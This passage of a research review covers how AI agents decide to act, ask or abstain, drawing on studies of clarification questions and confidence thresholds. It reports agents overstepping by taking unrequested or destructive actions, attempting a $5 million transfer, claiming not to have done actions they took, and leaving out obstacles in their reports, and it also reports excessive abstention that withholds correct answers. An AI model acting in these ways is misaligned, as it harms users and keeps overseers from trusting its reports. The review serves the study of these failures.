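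When these agents acted, they overstepped in 56 to 68 percent of runs. DeepSeek-v4 took the most correct actions because it almost always acted. Per hundred instructions, it took about 15 more correct actions than Haiku in Claude Code and overstepped about 19 more times. It is the better choice only if overstepping does less than 0.8 times as much harm as a correct action does good, which is unlikely when the action is a deletion. This comparison doesn't count the work Haiku could have done once the user answered its questions.

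Agents made the most mistakes when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the exact target, 68 percent of their actions were correct, compared with only 9 percent when the target was described most vaguely. An unclear action mattered less, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. Users can therefore prevent many mistakes by naming the exact branch or server.

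The agents took almost no account of how much harm a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the damage would stay contained and 64 percent when it would reach a shared or live system. Under the rule p > 1 − c/D, an agent should ask much more often when a mistake would do much more harm. These agents asked mainly when they could see several possible targets and had a specific question for the user.

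The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it, and recommend that harnesses include one. But the extra questions didn't reduce overstepping, which occurred in about 32 percent of runs in both harnesses. The model acted correctly in only 15.5 percent of runs in Codex, compared with 25 percent in OpenCode, so much of the extra asking replaced correct actions. A user could still get that work done by answering, but the agent needed to ask when it was about to overstep.

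The risk also depended on the kind of job. Agents did more than the job required in 60 percent of runs involving deployment and traffic settings and 77 percent of those involving infrastructure and monitoring. In the seven other areas, the rate ranged from 14 to 38 percent. A traffic setting usually affects many services at once, so an agent that tries to change one service may change them all. Ji and colleagues recommend human approval for work on such settings and consider full autonomy reasonable for jobs that affect a single object. Requiring approval only for a few dangerous kinds of action would also leave users with fewer requests to approve without checking.

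### Stopping partway through a task

An agent may discover a reason to stop only after it has started work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools, including many tasks outside programming. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, and the agent should complete one and stop or ask for clarification on the other. In one task, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

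An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did practically as well, with 59.4 percent, but had different strengths:

| Model | Completed the sound task | Stopped when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
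| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

The top two models score equally only when sound tasks and tasks that call for stopping are equally common. If only one task in ten called for stopping, then for every hundred tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro would complete about 12.6 more sound ones than Opus but fail to stop on about 1.4 more. Opus would be the better choice only if failing to stop did more than about nine times as much harm as failing to complete a sound task. That is plausible for bank transfers but less so for edits that version control can undo.

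Liu and colleagues found that models were no better at stopping when the task would change something than when it only called for a report, with correct abstention rates of 58.5 and 61.8 percent respectively. Similarly, in the infrastructure study, the possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted.

On the tasks that called for stopping, the agents behaved correctly 60 percent of the time. In 20 percent of runs, they carried on and gave the user a faulty result. In another 18 percent, they avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The remaining 2.6 percent were the most dangerous, because the agent took the action and then wrote as if it hadn't. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs on tasks that would change something.

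An agent may also act before it has looked for problems. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's conditions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. An agent can reduce this risk by starting with the steps that only read information and leaving any step it can't undo until last.

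But information alone is often not enough. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74 percent of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) found a similar gap outside programming. When models saw a professional-looking panel of market data, they gave a forecast on 54 percent of questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, compared with 6.5 percent when they saw only the question. When they first had to say whether anyone could know the answer, they called 90 percent of the questions unknowable and gave a forecast on only 0.4 percent of those. Declining was always a listed option in that experiment. FixedBench suggests that this matters, because permission to make no changes had a large effect there.

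### What a good question is worth

An agent that decides to ask must still choose a question useful enough to justify interrupting the user. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how much clarification can matter by making 750 programming problems ambiguous, either by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89 percent of the problems with full information and 9 percent of the ambiguous ones. This 80-point difference is close to the largest gain questions could bring, because the clarified versions supplied everything missing and reviewers had checked that nobody could solve the ambiguous versions without making assumptions.

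ClarEval also tested how well 11 coding agents recover missing requirements from a scripted user. The prompt encouraged them to ask, so the test measures how good their questions were, not whether they would ask unprompted. The turns in the table are the average number of exchanges before the agent recovered a requirement.

| Agent | Missing requirements recovered | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 |
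| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.6 |

GPT5-Coder tended to ask several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail and identified another gap only after getting a reply. Aider never recovered 60 percent of the requirements, and its average of 1.6 turns leaves them out, so the average overstates its efficiency.

### Training an agent to ask less and learn more

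Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask questions about incomplete bug reports before a separate coding agent starts work. They first removed different kinds of information from real reports, and the share of bugs the agent repaired fell from 43.8 percent to 23.7 percent. Information about the error itself, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, though the ranking was uncertain.

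They then trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples of good questions, followed by reinforcement learning. Another model scored each set of questions in four stages:

1. Are the answers missing from the report? Asking what the user has already said lowers the score.
2. Are the questions specific to this bug? Stock questions that would fit any report lower the score.
3. Could the user answer them? The scoring model checks whether the answers appear in the full report.
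4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that help most? Error details count about three times as much as a description of the expected behaviour.

Each stage contributes a quarter of the reward. A set that does badly at one stage scores zero and doesn't reach the next, so the model can't raise its score by asking easy questions whose answers are already in the report.

The researchers tested the result, called CLARITI, on 250 incomplete reports. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report.

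| Questions from | Bugs repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI without the stage 3 reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the stage 4 reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5's performance with 41 percent fewer questions. It asked about 21 questions for each additional repaired bug, compared with 39 for GPT-5. If each question takes the user one minute, CLARITI's questions are worthwhile when a repair saves more than 21 minutes. However, the full reports contained answers to only about 37 percent of its questions, roughly the same share as for GPT-5.

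The reward for answerable questions made the biggest difference, and without it, asking hardly helped. For a bug report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few people reporting such a bug would know.

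### Asking only when the answer would change the program

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, choose questions without extra training, by checking whether the answer would make any difference to the finished program. Their method works as follows:

1. The model lists possible questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with what the program should do, and those that the request already answers.
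3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs. The question survives only if the two groups give different results on at least one input, with at least two of the three programs in each group agreeing.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that earlier answers have settled.

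Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customers by name. The agent asks whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V because the answer changes the output, but it doesn't ask which sorting algorithm to use, since that doesn't affect the order.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones. On average, 45 percent of CONTRA's questions matched one that the test's creators considered necessary, and it asked 38 percent of the necessary questions. When the models decided for themselves what to ask, 42 percent of their questions were necessary, but they asked only 19 percent of the necessary ones.

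Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. GPT-5.5 found 37 percent of the necessary questions, up from 15 percent, but the share of its programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 56.1 to 57.3 percent. The most likely reason is that the models often guessed the missing details as the user wanted them, whereas in ClarEval the missing information was essential. For a program that the user can test and correct, gains this small may not justify even a few minutes of questions.

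CONTRA's main drawback is computing time, since it writes six programs for every question it checks. A faster version checks only the questions it is about to ask, which cuts the number of checks by 66 to 96 percent. It worked about as well as the original with three of the models but much worse with Gemini.

The researchers also built an add-on for Claude Code that lets the agent finish the change and then lists the decisions it made on the user's behalf. In a demonstration, a user asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The add-on reports that the feature needs a newer version of another package than the project requires, a problem the agent's own report leaves out. In a trial on 40 tasks, 46 percent of reported decisions explained what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what it could have done instead, up from 3 percent.

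Listing decisions for the user to review is a form of hedging. The user gets a working change immediately, with the doubtful choices marked, and can correct them later. This suits edits that are easy to undo, but not actions such as deleting a database, which the user may be unable to reverse. Fang and colleagues have not yet measured whether the lists save developers time.

An agent can also ask without stopping work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can send a question in Codex and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits before making consequential decisions. This makes asking less disruptive, because the user can answer when convenient.

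### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent can also leave part of a job undone and not say so. Suppose a user asks an agent to update the prices on a website from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet is missing. If the agent tidies the page, leaves the old prices in place and reports that it has finished, the user may not find out until a customer complains. The agent is right to leave the prices alone, but it should tell the user that it hasn't updated them.

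In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention such obstacles in two of the company's tests. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore become more careful in its actions while reporting them less completely.

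OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex. As in FixedBench, a change of wording produced much of the behaviour that users would want. Developers who use the models in other software may need to write similar instructions. They can also compare the agent's final report with the log of its commands, as Liu and colleagues did to catch agents that had acted but wrote as if they hadn't. If the log records that the agent failed to open the spreadsheet and the report omits this, the software can warn the user.

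## Setting a different threshold for each domain

A model that always abstains at the same confidence level will suit some requests and not others. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when the prompt gave no threshold, tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39 percent. That level is much too high for a script that the user can test in a minute, where the threshold in the earlier example was 3.3 percent, and much too low for a drug dose with a threshold of 90 percent.

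A compromise threshold can work badly in both domains. Suppose the hypothetical model that got 70 of 100 questions right were equally good at writing scripts and at history. On the scripts, it would score 69 by attempting everything and 54 with a threshold of 0.75. On history questions with a penalty of 9, it would score 20 with the right threshold of 0.9, but zero with 0.75, the same as a model that never answers.

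A developer can instead state a threshold in the prompt, train the model on many thresholds, or have the model always answer and use a separate confidence estimator to select which answers to show.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

This option takes the least work, since a company only has to write a different instruction for each product. Kalai and colleagues found that the four leading models in their experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to score above zero at thresholds of 0.75 or 0.9.

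Smaller models barely respond to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, while others also told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
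|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point when the line was included, and made the models slightly less cautious when it wasn't. A developer who tried only one threshold could easily conclude that the model was following the threshold. The line also made the models withhold many correct answers. At a threshold of 0.5, one version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, although it would have answered about 155 of those correctly.

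The models may not know how likely they are to be right, so Moon also ran a test that supplied the probability. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. An answer with a stated 70 percent chance of being correct should be given at a threshold of 0.5 and withheld at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but on ordinary questions its abstention rate still rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Evidently, a model that can apply the rule to a stated probability won't necessarily apply it to its own confidence.

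Terven and colleagues got a similar result with the same model before any training. The model answered 78 percent of 200 trivia questions at a stated threshold of 0.60 and 75 percent at 0.95, and about 44 percent of its answers were wrong at each threshold.

The largest model in Moon's tests had 32 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. A company can test its model by asking it the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether coverage falls as the threshold rises.

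### Training on many thresholds

If a model ignores the threshold, training it to follow the threshold may not work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, picked a random threshold for every training problem, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to abstain more, but by about the same amount at every threshold. It declined some problems even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carried no penalty.

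One difficulty with this kind of training, according to Terven and colleagues, is that a group of responses with no abstentions has the same effect on the model at every threshold. On their scale, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6 when the threshold is 0.6. When it is 0.9, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is one point in both cases, and the training only compares responses within the same group.

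They tried four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, with three runs of each. The versions differed in whether they compared four responses or eight, whether each question was paired with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty changed with the stated threshold or stayed fixed. None of these changes helped consistently, and some helped in one run and hurt in another. In the version trained with all three thresholds and a matching penalty, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two points. Coverage fell by the same amount in the version with a fixed penalty, so matching the penalty to the threshold added no visible control.

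Fine-tuning on examples did somewhat better. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on questions labelled "answer" or "abstain" for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, this version answered 93 percent of the questions. A company that asks for short replies could therefore remove most of the model's caution by accident.

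A developer can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with their logic puzzles. Moon notes that at high penalties those models beat a cutoff applied from outside. But the developer then has to train and run a model for every threshold.

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its confidence and a program applied the threshold afterwards. They averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, which gives the same formula as RLCR. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the ranking score was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy didn't fall. They also tried a reward that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which might suit a company whose users mostly want either quick drafts or near certainty.

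*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that compares confidence across questions. It takes a set of answers and finds the confidence cutoff that keeps the most answers without exceeding a chosen error rate. Training rewards the model for placing right answers above the cutoff and wrong ones below it, and repeats this for several error rates.

### Estimating confidence from outside

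A stated confidence is only one of the signals that a developer can compare with a threshold. The usual alternatives work as follows:

- **True-or-false judgement.** A second prompt shows the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true. The estimate is the probability the model gives to "True" as against "False".
- **Agreement between samples.** The model answers the question several times, and the estimate is the share of answers that agree.
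- **Semantic entropy.** This also uses several answers, but first groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Belfast" and "in the city of Belfast" count as one. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.5, and ten different meanings give 2.3. Higher entropy means lower confidence.
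- **Probe.** A small classifier predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it writes.

Sampling needs no labelled data, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer and can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. A probe adds almost no compute when the model is running, but someone has to collect answers marked right or wrong to train it.

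### What abstention training really improves

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether training a model to abstain works any better than filtering its answers afterwards. A trained model can have a lower selective risk because it gets more answers right or because it is better at choosing which ones to withhold. They separate these with a formula. Let c be the coverage and r the share of questions that the original model got wrong. Let A be the net number of wrong answers turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered, and let W be the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Then

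selective risk = r/c − A − W(1 − c)/c.

Suppose the original model got 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the model declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong. On the other 70, it gets five more right than the original did. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors in 70 answers, or about 16 percent. Without the five extra right answers, the error rate would have been about 23 percent. In this example, W is 24/30, or 80 percent, and A is 5/70, or about 7 percent.

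They applied the formula to TruthRL, the method with the three-way reward, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models would have wrongly answered 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. When the original models' answers were instead filtered by semantic entropy, at the same coverage, 84.6 percent of the withheld answers were wrong. The figure was 74.8 percent when filtering by the true-or-false judgement and 59.5 percent when filtering by the probability of the words in the answer. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good filter at choosing what to withhold. Its advantage came from a net gain of about five right answers for every hundred questions it answered.

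Ordinary training for accuracy can produce that gain too. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They first train the model with a right-or-wrong reward and no option to abstain. They then fit a confidence estimator to the trained model and withhold every answer whose estimated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

To compare TAPS with a model trained to abstain, the researchers set TAPS's threshold so that both answered the same number of questions. The table shows selective risk averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. The TruthRL column also averages over three abstention rewards.

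| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model trained to abstain | 29.0% | 27.4% | 32.0% |
| Original model with a probe | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |
| TAPS with semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| TAPS with a probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

With a probe, TAPS had a mean risk 8.1 points below R-Tuning, 9.4 below UCPO and, before rounding, 1.5 below TruthRL. The first two gaps are large, and even the original models with a probe beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The lead over TruthRL is much less certain. TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, which could be chance. The whole lead came from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse than TruthRL.

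Even if the methods tied, TAPS would suit a company with several products better, because it can change the threshold without retraining. Changing TruthRL's abstention reward had little effect on its coverage. Across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations. In another test, on one model, coverage was almost complete when the reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Raising the reward to −0.9 reduced coverage sharply, but raising it further, up to 0, made little difference. Training produced much the same model at −0.9 as at 0, although in theory a reward of −0.9 gives an answer threshold of 0.05, about right for a script that the user will test, and a reward of 0 gives 0.5.

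TruthRL isn't always this rigid. In Wei and colleagues' experiment where Llama could consult documents, the same three rewards moved coverage from about 85 to 66 percent. But each setting required its own training run. Adding a filter to a finished TruthRL model can only lower its coverage, because a filter can't supply answers to questions the model declined.

Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less useful for the filter, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy and the true-or-false judgement became worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after the training. A company that updates its model should therefore expect to refit its estimator.

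### Calibrating the estimator for each subject

Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. They collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a copy of the model, with a small set of added weights, to judge whether each answer was right. They then used 500 other TriviaQA questions to turn its judgements into probabilities. They compared the selector with the original model's true-or-false judgement, adjusted on the same 500 questions.

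The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and uses the scoring scale described above. The probabilities were not adjusted for NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
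| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Never answering | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The selector showed about 11 more right answers per hundred TriviaQA questions than the true-or-false judgement did, and no more wrong ones. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, where the true-or-false judgement let through only two answers in 2,000. At the 0.65 threshold, both methods answered about 40 percent of the questions, but the selector made fewer errors. Training the three selectors took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

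On NQ-Open, the selector scored below a model that never answers. At a threshold of 0.85, fewer than 15 percent of its answers should have been wrong, but 34 percent were. The automatic marking counted some right answers as wrong because of their form. A human review of a sample corrected some of these marking errors and raised the average score from −0.012 to −0.004, still below zero.

Moon found that the effect of moving a cutoff from one dataset to another depends on the direction. A cutoff calibrated on TriviaQA let the model answer too often on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than never answering. A cutoff calibrated on PopQA only made the model cautious on TriviaQA. When the cutoff was calibrated on the same questions as the test, it worked as intended. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, coverage fell from 46 to 17 and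 then 4 percent, and the share of answers that were right rose from 71 to 82 and then 89 percent.

Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics to state its confidence, and that confidence had the same weakness. On SimpleQA, it ranked answers better than the untrained model's confidence, scoring 0.70 instead of 0.56. But the model could answer only 6 percent of the questions correctly, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it would still have answered at least 40 percent of them wrongly.

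A company that wants a threshold of 0.9 for legal questions therefore needs legal questions with known answers to calibrate it, though it may not need many. In one of Moon's experiments with OLMo 3, a cutoff of 0.75 did worse than never answering when calibrated on 100 labelled questions. With 200 it did better than never answering, and with 2,540 it improved only a little more. The software also has to recognise the subject of a request. A request for a Python script may include a question about which version of NumPy introduced a feature, and the two parts need different thresholds.

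### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A filter that waits for a finished answer saves no computation, which is a drawback with reasoning models that write thousands of words before answering. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe that estimates after every token how likely the final answer is to be right. If the estimate falls below a chosen value, the model stops and abstains. The chosen value is the reward for abstaining, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so it works as an answer threshold. To train the probe, the researchers let the model finish many solutions and labelled every token in each by whether the final answer was right.

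They compared this with probes that trigger abstention before the model starts or at one fixed point. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Microsoft's small Phi-3 got 16 percent right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90 percent of the problems, it got 64 percent of the rest right, compared with 34 percent for the best alternative. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 43 to 91 percent, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative.

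At that setting, Phi-3 would give about 6 right answers per 100 problems instead of 16, and Qwen about 9 instead of 43. A student who can check a solution would do better with the full set of answers. A lower abstention rate loses fewer right answers. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, both models raised their accuracy from 87 or 88 percent to 92 percent by abstaining on a tenth of the problems.

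On average, the models stopped in the first half of their reasoning. At a 10 percent abstention rate, this saved 63 to 86 percent of the text that deciding before the start saved, and at 90 percent it saved almost as much. The probe also transferred well between the two sets of problems, always beating the other methods. But both sets contain math problems, so this is an easier test than moving from trivia to another kind of factual question. Davidov and colleagues also measured how well the probe ranked the problems at a given abstention rate, not whether its probabilities stayed accurate.

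### Code, long answers and actions

Most of this evidence comes from short factual questions and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues say that larger models, questions with retrieved documents and agent tasks still need to be tested. Davidov and colleagues mention code as a suitable use because a program can check the result, but they tested only mathematics and avoiding toxic text.

This gap hardly matters for a script that the user will run, because even a poor estimator is good enough there. A good estimator would be most useful for code that nobody can test properly, but Rathnasuriya and Yang found no method that predicted well which programs would fail.

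A long answer needs a separate confidence estimate for each claim. Wu and colleagues had their model divide a mathematical solution into steps and state its confidence in each, so that software could highlight the steps below the user's threshold. They had labels only for the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one figure for training. Multiplying them lets the model overstate its confidence in each step, because ten steps at 80 percent come to 11 percent overall. Using the lowest confidence pushes the model to identify the weakest step. This raised the ranking score for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right. It would be harder to train a model this way on biographies, which have no final answer to check.

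Very high thresholds, such as the 99.9 percent for deleting a live database without asking, are also difficult to verify. A company would need about 3,000 test cases without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an estimator's errors at that level are rarer than one in a thousand. Few companies have that many realistic deletions to test on, so it is more practical to have the agent always ask before such actions.
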